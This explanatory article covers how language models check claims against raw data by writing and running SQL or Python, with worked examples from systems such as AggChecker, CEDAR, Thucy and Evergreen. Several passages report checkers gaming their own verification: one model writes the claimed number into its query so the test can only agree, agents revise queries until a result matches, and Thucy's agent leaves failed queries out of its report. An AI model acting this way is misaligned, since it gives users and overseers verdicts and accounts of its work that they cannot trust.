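# Checking claims against raw data with code written by language models, and how far the results can be trusted

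## How a claim is checked by running code on the data

A large language model is a computer system that is trained on very large amounts of text and can write text, including working code. It can check a statement about a dataset by writing a short program that calculates the relevant figure, running the program on the data, and comparing the result with the figure in the statement. Researchers have built such checkers for newspaper articles, city crime statistics and hospital records, and closely related systems answer questions about data from fitness watches.

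### From claim to verdict

Suppose a health app sends its user the message "You took more than 8,000 steps on five of the last seven days." This is a *claim*, a statement about a dataset that is true, false or undecidable given that data. The app, or the language model that writes its messages, is the *claimant*. The *raw data* are the stored, unsummarised records the claim is about. Here they are one row per day, with a date and a step count. For the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, the counts were 9,120, 8,450, 6,310, 10,300, 8,000, 11,240 and 7,150.

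The *checker* is the model, its tools and its decision rule taken together. To write a program that fits the data, the model needs the *schema*, meaning the names, types and links of the tables and columns. For data in tables the program is often a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the translation of a sentence into such a query goes by the name *text-to-SQL*. A query for the step claim could look like this:

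```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM daily_summary
WHERE day BETWEEN '2026-11-23' AND '2026-11-29'
  AND steps > 8000;
```

The database software runs the query. It keeps the rows that fall within the dates and exceed 8,000 steps, counts them, and returns 4. Comparing this result with the claimed number, 5, is trivial in this case. The checker's output is called its *verdict*, and here it is "contradicted". If the query had returned 5, the verdict would have been "supported". If the data cannot settle a claim, such as a claim by the app that its user walks more than the neighbours do, the right verdict is "not enough information". Returning this verdict is called *abstention*.

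The program can also be in a language other than SQL. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Google that writes Python to check almost the same claim, phrased as a question: "On how many of the last seven days did I exceed 5,000 steps?" The system is an *agent*, a model that works in a loop, running code, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the broader textbook definition, which covers anything that acts, observes the effect and adapts.

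### Why the model writes a program

With only seven step counts, a current model could simply read them and count. The case for using code is stronger when the numbers are larger or there are more rows.

One part of that case is arithmetic. In 2022 several groups began having models write calculations as programs, which an interpreter (the software that runs code) then carried out. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names PAL and Program of Thoughts as representative of this program-aided reasoning. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, on school word problems. Codex solved 65.6% of the problems when it reasoned in prose and 72.0% when it wrote Python. They then replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, and Codex solved 23.1% in prose and 61.2% with Python. In 16 of 25 cases that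 they examined by hand, the prose reasoning was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the errors in those cases came from the arithmetic rather than from misunderstanding the problem.

Newer models are much better at sums than Codex, but counting and totalling over a long input has stayed hard for longer. *OOLONG* (Bertsch and Pratapa, 2025) found that the leading models of late 2025 struggled to judge many items one by one and combine the results, even at moderate input lengths. Among models with downloadable weights, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Next-80B got 92.6% of such aggregate questions right with 32,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 59.6% with 200,000. GLM-4.6 fell from 86.7% to 19.6%. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026),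 which covers GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, reports that several models do well on the easier versions of its tasks but that performance "uniformly crashes" as the difficulty rises. All of these models now have successors, which may do better, but a `COUNT` in SQL is already exact for any number of rows.

Often the data is too large to fit in a model's input. A few thousand customer reviews can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Evergreen* (2026). The databases in *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026), which was built to test checkers, average about 110 million tokens, while the longest-input models it cites accept one to two million. A program can run where the data is stored and return only its result to the model. But plain queries can't check some claims about reviews. No column records whether a reviewer found the staff rude, so to check a claim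 about how many did, each review has to be read and judged. *Evergreen* adds operations for such judgements to the ordinary query language.

Other people can also check and reuse a program. Zong, Hekmati and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models with Internet of Things Applications*, preferred scripts to a chatbot's built-in data analysis because anyone can read a script and run it again, while the user of a chat interface cannot fully see which operations produced the answer. Someone who doubts the step query can also change it, for example by raising the threshold to 10,000 or looking at the previous week, without asking the model for anything.

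The last reason is privacy. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker for hospital records that gives the language model the claim, its medical terms and the schema, but never a patient's records. The query the model writes runs on a local machine. This protection depends on the design and is easy to lose. In the system that Merrill and colleagues built, the model receives the results of each program, which are usually averages and trends but don't have to be. An agent that can list a column's values, so that it spells them correctly in a query, also sees any private data in that column.

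### What running the program guarantees

Running the code guarantees that the computer carried out the stated computation on the stored data. If the step query returns 4, exactly four rows met its conditions. A model that only reads the table and writes "four" may have produced the number without counting.

The computation must also express the claim correctly. If the step query used `>=` instead of `>`, it would count Friday, which had exactly 8,000 steps. The query would then return 5 and the verdict would change to "supported", although the claim was "more than 8,000". A mistake like this is called a *silent error* because the program runs without an error message and returns a plausible but wrong result.

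Zong and colleagues found a less obvious problem when they asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a 24-hour moving average of temperature. Both models used the same function from a Python library, but Gemini set the window to 48, treating the setting as a number of data points, where the researchers expected 24. Either number gives a smooth, plausible curve. To tell which is right, a reviewer has to know how the function interprets the number and how often the sensor took a reading, and the output shows neither.

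The share of programs that run is therefore a poor measure of a checker's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of their generated queries failed to execute, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the others computed the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues likewise say that the interpreter in their method gets the calculation right provided the program is correct.

Running code does not guarantee that the data are right, either. If the user took a long walk on Wednesday while the watch was on its charger, the row still holds 6,310, the query still returns 4, and the checker contradicts a true claim. Theologitis and Suciu (2025), whose system in *Thucy* checks claims against public databases, state that they treat the sources as reliable. This assumption is reasonable, but it means that a query over police records counts only the crimes that the police recorded.

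A verdict of "contradicted" therefore holds if the program correctly tests the claim and the data are accurate. Running the code, even repeatedly, doesn't establish either condition.

### A claim comes with its own answer

The claim "you exceeded 8,000 steps on five days" can be checked by running the same query that would answer "On how many days did I exceed 8,000 steps?" and comparing the result with five. Unlike the question, the claim includes a number, which is evidence about which query the claimant had in mind.

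Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, built a system on this observation before language models could write the queries. AggChecker, as they called it, was meant to work like a spell checker for numbers in articles. They defined a claim as a passage stating that some query *q*, run on the database, gives a certain result after rounding. The claim is correct if the real result rounds to the stated one. The trouble is that nobody hands the system *q*. So AggChecker assembled many candidate queries from parts (a function such as a count or an average, a column, some conditions) and gave each a probability:

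Pr(*q* | *S*, *E*) ∝ Pr(*S* | *q*) × Pr(*E* | *q*) × Pr(*q*)

*S* is how well the words around the number match the parts of the query. Pr(*q*) is a prior that the system learned from the other claims in the same article, since articles tend to keep to a theme. *E* is the results of running the candidate queries. If a candidate's result rounds to the claimed number, its middle factor is *p*, the assumed share of claims that are true; if not, the factor is 1 − *p*. When *p* is high, a match makes a candidate much more probable.

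Their example comes from an article on suspensions in American football, which counted four lifetime bans, three for repeated substance abuse and one for gambling. For the gambling ban, a query counting all gambling suspensions at first ranked above the correct query, which counted only indefinite ones, because nothing in the wording linked "lifetime bans" to the database entry "indef". When the queries were run, the first returned 5 and the correct one returned 1, which matched the article's count. The correct query then led by 0.197 to 0.059.

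Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 392 claims from 53 published articles. The correct answers came from *reference queries*, which people had written or vetted. About a third of the articles contained an error. Working alone, the system caught 70.8% of the false claims. The rest were *missed errors*, false claims that the checker marks as true. Only 36.2% of the claims it flagged were false, and the others were *false alarms*, true claims marked as false. It did better as an assistant. Eight users who could pick from its suggested queries verified claims six times as fast as they did by writing SQL themselves. The articles in that trial contained only three false claims in total, so the trial is better evidence of speed than of accuracy.

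Some systems now follow the same steps with a language model as the translator. In *CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025), GPT models write the SQL, and the system uses the claimed number to help decide whether to trust the query. Since wrong numbers in articles tend to be close to the right ones, a query counts as plausible if its result is of the same order of magnitude as the claim. If the result is far off, the system tries again or moves to a more expensive method. The drawback is that a wildly false claim looks at first like a bad translation.

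A model that sees the claimed number can also write it into the query. When Jayasekara and Trummer gave a model the unaltered claim that Malaysia Airlines had had two fatal accidents, it wrote a query containing the 2, which could return only 2 or nothing. They now replace the number with an "x" before the model sees the claim, and an agent that tests its queries is told only whether a result is close to the claimed number, too high or too low.

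Masking stops the copying but does not remove the bias towards agreement, as the step claim shows. A checker that tries `>`, gets 4, learns that this is slightly too low and then tries `>=` will find a match and stop there with the wrong query. Jo and colleagues called a match a strong signal "but not decisive", and this caution applies more strongly to a model that can rewrite its query until the numbers agree.

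### Why this counts as oversight

Many checkable claims go unchecked because checking is tedious and technical. Theologitis and Suciu give the example of Seattle's city attorney, who wrote that property crime and violent crime fell in 2024. The city publishes its crime records from 2008 onwards and updates them almost daily, so any resident could download them to test the claim, but would give up on finding column names such as "NIBRS Group AB". Their system takes the claim as written, explores the database, and returns a verdict with the SQL that produced it. A reader who knows SQL can then widen the query to all types of crime or break it down by neighbourhood.

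A person can oversee an analysis they could not have done themselves by having its statements tested, whether those come from an official, a colleague or another language model. They only need to judge whether one query fits one sentence, and even that may not require SQL. The checker that Zhang and colleagues built returns the patient records its query found, so that a physician can check whether they support the claim. The owner of the watch could do the same with the seven daily counts, and would notice that the result depends on Friday's count.

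## Stating a claim so that a program can test it

A reader can judge whether a query fits a sentence only if the sentence makes one definite claim, and sentences in ordinary prose seldom do. Suppose the health app writes, "You slept at least seven hours a night over the last two weeks, and it's paying off: your resting heart rate is down." This makes one claim about sleep, another about heart rate, and a third that the sleep lowered the heart rate. It also leaves out what "down" is measured against. Before code can test the sentence, someone has to separate the claims and fill in what each leaves open.

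### Splitting a passage into claims

A language model can do the splitting. In *Evergreen*, the system for checking claims about reviews, a model breaks each sentence into a list of claims. A second call then replaces pronouns and partial names with what they refer to, using the whole passage as context. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a longer procedure, in which the model selects what is verifiable, rewrites it to stand alone, works out how its parts relate, and then divides it. The relations matter because splitting can remove them. If the app's sentence is split into "you slept at least seven hours a night" and "your resting heart rate is down", both claims may be true, but the statement about cause is lost.

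The same procedure can also return "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of a claim. A model without that option has to turn a vague remark into a definite claim that nobody made. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises existing methods for either ignoring ambiguity or assuming that it can always be resolved.

A checker that doesn't split sentences into separate claims needs a rule for sentences it can only partly test. The prompt in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) tells the model not to let an unverifiable side clause override a supported main claim. Under that rule, the app's whole sentence, including the claim about cause, could pass because of the sleep figures alone. *SciLens* (2026) has its model first separate the parts a table can check from "background", such as mechanisms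 and motivations, which the table need not prove. That is safer, provided the user can see which parts the verdict covers.

### The readings of one claim

The sleep claim, "you slept at least seven hours a night over the last two weeks", is in plain English, so a programmer still has to choose the measure, the records to include, the time window, the unit, the handling of missing records, the comparison and the rounding.

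The sleep records that Google makes available to health apps include two possible measures. Minutes in the sleep period run from bedtime to wake time, while minutes asleep, by Google's definition, normally include only light, deep and REM sleep. In the documentation's example night, the two values are 480 and 455. A 25-minute difference can easily determine whether a night falls above or below the seven-hour threshold.

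The population and the unit depend on what counts as a night's sleep. Google stores a nap as a separate session, so a program that adds up all sessions counts an afternoon nap as part of the night's sleep. Each night also needs a date, since most begin on one day and end on the next. "The last two weeks" could mean the last fourteen calendar nights, or only the nights that the watch recorded. As for the comparison, "at least seven hours a night" can describe the average or every night. An average of six hours and 58 minutes reaches seven hours only if the program rounds it.

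Three of these choices alone (mean or every night, calendar or recorded nights, time asleep or time in bed) give eight readings, but the readings are not independent. For a fixed set of nights with complete records, the claim holds on every reading if the user slept at least seven hours every night, because the mean and the time in bed are then at least seven hours too. It fails on every reading if even the mean time in bed is below seven hours. The choice of reading affects the verdict only when neither condition is met.

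One full specification would be:

> The claim covers the minutes asleep in the main sleep session, excluding naps, that ended on each morning from 16 to 29 November 2026. It is true if all 14 values are at least 420, without rounding. It is false if any recorded value is below 420. If no recorded value is below 420 but a night has no record, the data are not enough to settle the claim.

This version is strict, and a more lenient app might reasonably use the mean. It would then have to show that the mean covers only the recorded nights, and how many there were, because the mean over all fourteen is unknown when one is missing.

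Vague words need the same treatment. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025) lists "poor", "substantial" and "a large margin" among the things that made claims about scientific tables hard to verify, along with unclear references such as "this model". A program can test a claim that uses "substantial" only after someone has set a numerical threshold for it.

### The form of the claim determines the query

Once the terms are fixed, most claims about data fall into a few logical forms.

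| Form | Example | What the query does |
|---|---|---|
| Count | "You passed 8,000 steps on five days" | Counts the matching rows and compares the result with 5 |
| Average | "You slept seven hours on average" | Averages one column over the chosen rows |
| All | "You slept seven hours every night" | Searches for a row that breaks the condition |
| At least *k* | "At least five vegetarians enjoyed the burgers" | Counts matching rows and can stop at the *k*th |
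| Share | "Most reviews are positive" | Divides the matching rows by all rows |
| Ranking | "This branch has the best service" | Computes one value per branch, sorts them and reads off the position |
| Trend | "Your resting heart rate is down" | Computes one value per period, then compares periods or fits a line |
| Comparison of groups | "You sleep longer at weekends" | Computes the same value for both groups and subtracts |

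*Evergreen* gives several of these forms a precise definition. Let *R* be the set of rows within the claim's scope, and let φ(*t*) be a condition that is true or false for each row *t*. If *c* rows satisfy φ, "some" means *c* ≥ 1, "at least *k*" means *c* ≥ *k*, and "all" means that *c* equals the number of rows in *R*. A group's rank is one plus the number of distinct group values above its own, so tied groups share a rank. The forms can also nest. "All McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service quality" becomes

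∀*G*: |{*t* ∈ *G* : φ(*t*)}| ≥ 2,

where each *G* holds the reviews of one location. The query counts the complaints at each location and then checks that every count is at least two.

Under this definition of "all", a claim is true whenever *R* is empty, because no row breaks the condition. If a watch recorded nothing for two weeks, the query would confirm "you slept seven hours every night" unless it also counted the recorded nights.

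Even a simple count or average can depend on an unstated choice. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) collects such cases from BIRD, a widely used set of test questions about databases. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts transactions and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. An average depends on what gets equal weight. Suppose one film costs $6 to rent for two days and another costs $6 for six. The mean of their daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average duration is $1.50. In a well-known dispute over public debt and growth, a study that gave each country equal weight reported that high-debt economies shrank by 0.1% a year. Weighting each year equally and correcting errors in the data changed the result to growth of 2.2%.

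### When a model has to judge each row

φ can be a comparison between numbers, as for a step count, or a model's judgement, as for "complains about poor service". In *Evergreen*, a model labels each review, and the database engine does the counting, grouping and ranking.

*Evergreen* tested its system on 32 claims, half of them true, about three sets of restaurant reviews and three sets of customer-support conversations, each with between 1,197 and 3,167 entries. Some claims came from summaries that Llama 3.3 70B had written, and the researchers adapted or wrote the others. With Claude Opus 4.6 judging each row, the system flagged all 16 false claims and two true ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The paper's first version, in April 2026, had reported a perfect score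 on 16 claims, all about restaurants.

Checking a claim this way cost $5.05 on average, compared with $15.88 when the model read every row. Most of the saving comes from stopping early, for example at the first counterexample to an "all" claim. With Qwen3-VL, the system scored 0.87 at 18 cents a claim. The best rival, an agent that wrote its own Python and called Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do the reading, scored 0.83 at $1.29. Opus 4.6, without a query and with as many rows as fit in its input, scored 0.81 at 95 cents. On 32 claims, the gap between 0.94 and 0.83 is about three verdicts.

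Generating the queries cost about five cents a claim, and the researchers found every one equivalent to the query they had written by hand. But they had also told the system what the vague words meant, for instance that "common" meant at least 10%. The test therefore shows that a model can reliably translate a claim whose terms are already defined, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can define those terms itself.

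The remaining errors came from the labels. Opus's row judgements matched the reference labels about 96% of the time when it read everything. At that rate, roughly 107 of the 2,687 conversations about Uber would get a wrong label, which makes a claim such as "776 customers complained about poor driver behavior" very hard to confirm exactly. The reference labels were majority votes of three models, but one of the researchers checked 104 of them blind and agreed with 98%.

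"All" claims are fragile in a different way, because one wrong label is enough to overturn them. In one test, a system using Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right verdict on "The reviews do not mention any vegan options" when it stopped early, but the wrong one when it read every review and found a false counterexample. If a model wrongly flags one review in a thousand, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false counterexample among that restaurant's 1,609 reviews is about 80%. Sampling can instead miss a few real exceptions, because the test's settings allowed the system to accept an "all" claim once it was confident that at least 95% of rows satisfied it.

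Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how such labelling errors affect conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the most capable models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and the risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance. By choosing among the models and a few prompt wordings, they could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Better models should lower the 31% error rate. The false positives are a reason to settle on the labelling prompt before anyone sees the result, and to have people label a sample of rows as a check.

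### Claims that the data cannot settle

Labelling cannot establish whether more sleep lowered the app user's heart rate. The records can show that both changed, and in what order, but the user may also have stopped drinking coffee or recovered from a cold. Testing a causal claim requires an experiment or assumptions from outside the data. A checker can test for the two changes and leave the cause undecided.

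A value judgement like "You slept well" becomes testable if someone supplies a standard, such as seven hours of sleep, but the result then depends on that standard, which doesn't come from the data.

Claims about things that nobody recorded are harder to spot, because the database may still contain a number for them. Google's sleep records include a field for the minutes a user took to fall asleep. In automatically generated logs this field defaults to 0, because the watch cannot detect when the user began trying to sleep. A query testing the claim "you fell asleep immediately every night" would find zeros and support it.

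### Who settles an ambiguity

When a sentence has several reasonable readings, the checker can pick one or ask which one is meant. Picking one avoids trying people's patience with questions, many of which would make no difference, but a checker often doesn't mention that it picked.

Xu and colleagues measured this on 204 requests, each of which left one calculation choice open. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of two families (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna), and told them to state any important assumption and give SQL for other readings. When a request specified the reading, the models answered correctly 80–98% of the time. When a request left the reading open, Sonnet returned both readings in 58% of the cases where it could compute both, and Luna in 15%. The models did worst on ties, where none of them gave both readings in more than one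 test. Users also can't rely on the models to follow a fixed convention. On these requests the models mostly chose the reading that benchmark authors usually take, but on BIRD's own questions about ties and counts they more often chose the other.

A model that can ask for clarification may still ask too few questions or poor ones. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, built tasks with gaps such as vague terms ("elderly people"), unstated decimal precision and missing background knowledge. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of them in a scripted conversation and 17% when it could decide what to do. Those figures also reflect follow-up tasks and hard SQL. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, isolated the effect of asking by keeping only 171 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 could solve once it had every clarification. It solved 22.8% of them without asking anything and 74.3% when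 it could question a simulated user. When it could ask, it averaged only 2.3 questions per task, against 3.6 open points. In 40.4% of the tasks it got the right result without having asked about every open point, so it had partly guessed. Telling it to ask ten questions raised accuracy to 88.9%, but many of the questions were unimportant or could not be answered by the user.

A program can find out which questions matter by running the alternatives. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a system that asks about a choice only when changing that choice alone changes the answer. On simulated sales data, asking about everything took four questions per task, and 79% of them were irrelevant. The system asked fewer than one question per task and was equally accurate.

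However, two readings of a claim can agree on the stored data only because a value is missing. In their example, three completed orders total $100 and a pending order has no amount. Summing all orders or only the completed ones gives $100, because SQL's SUM ignores missing values. If the pending order turns out to be worth $50, the totals are $150 and $100. The sleep claim has the same problem when a night is missing. The mean and every-night readings of the claim may both hold on the recorded nights, but a five-hour night that the watch missed would make only the every-night reading false.

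When a request can be read in more than one way, Xu and colleagues favour showing the alternatives over asking the user which one was meant. Their system first checks whether a request is ambiguous, then answers each reading separately. With simulated users, it needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked. Once the user picks a reading, Xu and colleagues recommend adding it to the original request as one clause, because having a model rewrite the whole request lost other details and cut accuracy by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

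This suits claims particularly well because, unlike a question, a claim has someone with a stake in the answer. A claimant who sees the results first can say they meant whichever reading came out true. The checker should therefore list the reasonable readings before it runs any tests, and give a single verdict only if they all produce the same result. Otherwise it can report each result, for example that the user averaged seven hours of sleep but fell short on three nights. Readers can then decide which of these the claim had led them to believe.

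## Having a model write and run the test

The simplest checker asks a model for one query and runs it as written. A more expensive one lets an agent look at the data, try queries and revise them. CEDAR, which Jayasekara and Trummer built to check claims in articles, starts with a single request and brings in an agent if the result looks wrong.

### One query from the schema

The single request gives the model the claim with its number replaced by "x", the table's columns, and the paragraph the claim came from. The instructions tell the model to think of a question whose answer is x and then write SQL that answers it. They also suggest a form for the query, such as one count divided by another for a percentage. Once CEDAR has translated one claim in a document, it adds that claim and its query to later requests as an example.

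This takes little compute and is often sufficient, but the model gets only one try. Jayasekara and Trummer's *Demonstrating CEDAR* gives the example of a survey claim that 29% of people aged 60 and over got their weather from local news. The model's first query returned a count of all respondents in that age group instead of a percentage, and the system rejected it. In other cases the query has the right form, but the model doesn't know how a name is spelled in the table because the schema lists the columns but not all the values in them.

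### An agent that can look at the data

CEDAR's agent alternates between writing down what to do next and doing it, a pattern known as ReAct. It has one tool that lists the distinct values in a column and another that runs a query and returns the result with a short comment on how it compares with the claimed value.

One article said that the French drink 370 glasses of wine per person a year, compared with just x in the US. The agent began with this query:

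```sql
SELECT "wine_servings" FROM table WHERE "country" = 'United States'
```

No row matched, and the tool returned an error. The agent then listed the values in the `country` column, found "USA", changed the query and got 84, the number in the article.

It could recover because the mistake was visible. If the claim had been about the number of American entries in the table, a `COUNT(*)` with "United States" would have returned 0, which looks like a valid answer. Running the code mainly helps a model fix queries that crash or return nothing. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model with downloadable weights, still got 672 questions wrong after a chance to correct itself. In 640 of them, the query ran normally.

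An agent can also spread a calculation over several queries. For the weather claim, it counted 258 respondents aged 60 and over, then 74 of them who named local TV news, and finally ran `SELECT (74*100.0/258)`. The result was 28.682, which rounds to 29. The last query doesn't refer to the survey, so it would be poor evidence by itself. CEDAR therefore replaces each constant with the earlier query that returned it, which produces one query that calculates the percentage from the table. But it matches constants by value alone. If an unrelated query had returned 100, CEDAR could substitute that query for the 100 in the percentage formula, and the combined query would give the same result but no longer express the claim.

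### Why CEDAR hides the claimed number

The full Malaysia Airlines claim was that the carrier's two fatal accidents that year were its first since 1995. With the number hidden, the model wrote:

```sql
SELECT fatal_accidents_00_14
FROM airlinesafety
WHERE airline = 'Malaysia Airlines';
```

With the number visible, it wrote:

```sql
SELECT 2 AS fatal_accidents
FROM airlinesafety
WHERE airline = 'Malaysia Airlines'
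  AND fatal_accidents_00_14 = 2;
```

This second query returns nothing if the table holds any number other than 2, but it also returns nothing if the model misspelt the airline's name. An empty result therefore doesn't clearly contradict the claim, although a non-empty one can support it.

Even the good query tests only part of the sentence. Judging by its name, the column covers 2000 to 2014, so a value of 2 doesn't show that both accidents happened in the same year, or that there were none in the late 1990s. CEDAR checks one value per claim and uses the rest of the sentence only to help the model find the right query.

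### Searching until a query agrees

An agent that can't see the number in the claim can still use feedback on its results to keep changing its query until a result agrees with the claim.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that a claim is false and that each wrong query has a 5% chance of matching it anyway. An agent that makes eight independent tries, all with wrong queries, and stops at the first match will end up supporting the false claim with probability

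1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34,

or about 34%. With 20 tries it would be 64%. These are realistic numbers of tries. In the CLAIMDB test, Theologitis and colleagues allowed each agent 20 calls to the database, and the most accurate models averaged roughly four to eight, although some of those calls only explored the data.

In practice, an agent's attempts are not independent. An agent that keeps making the same mistake gains nothing from another attempt, so its risk is lower than the formula gives. But if an agent loosens a condition after learning that its result was too small, it is no longer picking wrong queries at random, and its risk is higher.

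CEDAR's tolerance gives some protection, because a query's result only has to be of the same order of magnitude as the claimed value. CEDAR can therefore accept a query that returns four days when the health app claimed five, and contradict the claim. The tolerance doesn't help when a claim is wildly false, because CEDAR then rejects the right query and keeps looking for another.

A stricter design would let the agent see errors, empty results and column values while it writes the query, but compare the result with the claim only after the query is final. This would remove a useful clue about which query the claimant had in mind. A compromise is to let the agent compare results with the claim as it writes, and record how many queries it tried before one matched, because a match on the first try is better evidence than a match on the eighth.

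### Choosing a sequence of methods

CEDAR decides in advance which methods to try, in what order and how many times. It bases this schedule on the accuracy and cost of each method on a labelled sample. Let *A*ᵢ be the probability that attempt *i* translates a claim correctly, and *C*ᵢ its expected cost. For a whole sequence, Jayasekara and Trummer give

success = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *A*ᵢ)

expected cost = Σᵢ *C*ᵢ ∏_{j<i} (1 − *A*ⱼ)

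The first formula gives the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. In the second, the system pays for an attempt only if all the earlier ones have failed. Suppose a single request succeeds 60% of the time and costs one cent, while an agent succeeds 80% of the time and costs ten. Together they succeed in 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92% of cases, in either order. Starting with the single request costs 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 cents on average, and starting with the agent costs 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 10.2 cents.

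In tests, CEDAR could choose among single requests to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-4. With a success target of 99%, it checked the 392 claims from the AggChecker test for $18.12, or just under five cents each. It still missed about one false claim in ten, so the 99% target is not a good guide to how often CEDAR is right.

One reason is that both formulas assume that tries are independent, whether they use the same method or different ones. Jayasekara and Trummer call this a simplification, and their scheduler departs from it by preferring sequences with more distinct methods, because in practice variety helps more than repetition. They found the formulas good enough for choosing a schedule, a less demanding use than predicting accuracy.

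Repeated runs on a single question do look independent, since *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found almost no correlation between one text-to-SQL run and the next on the same question. But a model can get some questions wrong on every run, which makes a single average misleading. Suppose half the claims are easy and half are hard, and a method succeeds 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. At least one of five tries would succeed for nearly all the easy claims but only 41% of the hard ones, or about 70% of claims overall. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 50% gives 97%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect for repeated attempts at problems in general: the failure rate falls exponentially with more attempts on any one problem, but much more slowly on average across problems, because a few are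 very hard.

Using different models helps more, provided they tend to get different claims wrong. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) cites results for an older system, PET-SQL, on the Spider benchmark. A vote among several queries from one model improved accuracy by about 0.8%, and a vote among different models improved it by up to 6.9%.

The formulas also leave out wrong queries that look right. *A*ᵢ is the probability of a correct translation, but CEDAR only checks whether a result is plausible, and it stops at the first plausible result. Suppose each attempt produces a correct query 60% of the time, a wrong but plausible one 10% of the time, and an implausible one otherwise. However many times CEDAR retries, it will end with a correct query in at most 86% of cases (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)), while the formula approaches 100%. A wrong but plausible query can also lead to more mistakes, since CEDAR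 may use it as the example for the other claims in the document.

A better test for accepting a query would therefore help more than additional retries. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) compared two such tests on 490 questions from Spider, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating right queries from wrong ones. Checking whether a model's own repeated queries agree scored 0.618. Using GPT-4o as a separate judge scored 0.712 but would still let many wrong queries through.

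### Thucy: several agents and a report with the SQL

Thucy, which Theologitis and Suciu presented in December 2025, divides the work among four agents. A *Verifier* receives the claim and plans the check. It can call on three specialists:

- The *Data Expert* surveys the connected databases and returns a one-paragraph summary of what they contain.
- The *Schema Expert* answers questions about tables and columns.
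- The *SQL Expert* receives a question and the relevant parts of the schema, tries out queries, and returns an answer with the SQL that supports it.

The Verifier repeats this cycle until it has enough for a verdict and a report. It never queries a database directly, because the column lists and raw results would soon fill its input. The researchers could therefore use an expensive model, GPT-5, for the Verifier and cheaper ones for the specialists. Splitting the work may also help by keeping the claimed number from the SQL Expert, which works from a question rather than the claim, although nothing in the published design prevents the Verifier from passing it on.

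The Seattle city attorney claimed that property crime and violent crime fell in 2024. Thucy returned a query that counted incidents by year and category. Property crime had risen from 40,951 to 41,220 and violent crime from 5,435 to 5,477, so the verdict was "Inaccurate". Theologitis and Suciu ran the query themselves and found the same counts on the police department's public dashboard.

A news report that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen by 36% between the summers of 2024 and 2025 was harder for Thucy to check. It defined "downtown" as three neighbourhoods, then tried adding a fourth, found no figure near 36% and again returned "Inaccurate". It did not account for the fact that about half the values in the neighbourhood column were missing. The researchers spotted this because they could read the SQL.

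They then tried defining downtown by distance from the central library. Within 0.5 km, violent crime had risen by 23%. Within 0.7 km it had fallen by 22%, and within 1.5 km by 4%. Someone who wanted to confirm or refute the claim could have picked whichever radius suited them. The original source settled the question by specifying that the figure referred to the police department's M sector. With that wording, Thucy counted 105 incidents in the first summer and 67 in the second, a fall of 36.19%, and returned "Verified". The final query is convincing because the claimant's own words fixed the area. A match found by trying one radius after another would have been much weaker evidence.

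Thucy's main test was TabFact, a set of true and false claims about Wikipedia tables. It got 94.3% of them right with GPT-5-mini as the specialists and 93.7% with GPT-4o-mini. The best earlier result was 88.7%, from AutoTQA running on GPT-4-turbo. It's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the division of labour, since the Verifier was GPT-5 in both versions and none of the earlier systems used a model that strong. The researchers also didn't test the system with individual agents removed.

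TabFact also leaves most of the design untested. Each claim concerns one table small enough for a model to read in full, so the system doesn't have to find the right database or connect several tables. Theologitis and Suciu acknowledge the mismatch and say they knew of no suitable larger test. The difference also shows in the cost of checking a claim, which is about five cents for TabFact but 20 cents for a claim like the one about downtown Seattle.

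The SQL Expert has instructions to leave failed and exploratory queries out of the report. This makes the evidence much easier to follow, but the reader can't tell how many other queries the agent tried or whether one of them gave a different result. In the downtown case, Thucy mentioned both of its definitions, but this was the agent's choice in writing its notes. A complete record would have to come from the software that runs the queries.

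### SQL or Python

A model can also write the test in Python, usually with pandas, a library for working with tables. In SQL, the model describes the result it needs and the database software works out the steps. With pandas, the model has to write the steps itself, which allows more kinds of analysis but also creates more chances for mistakes.

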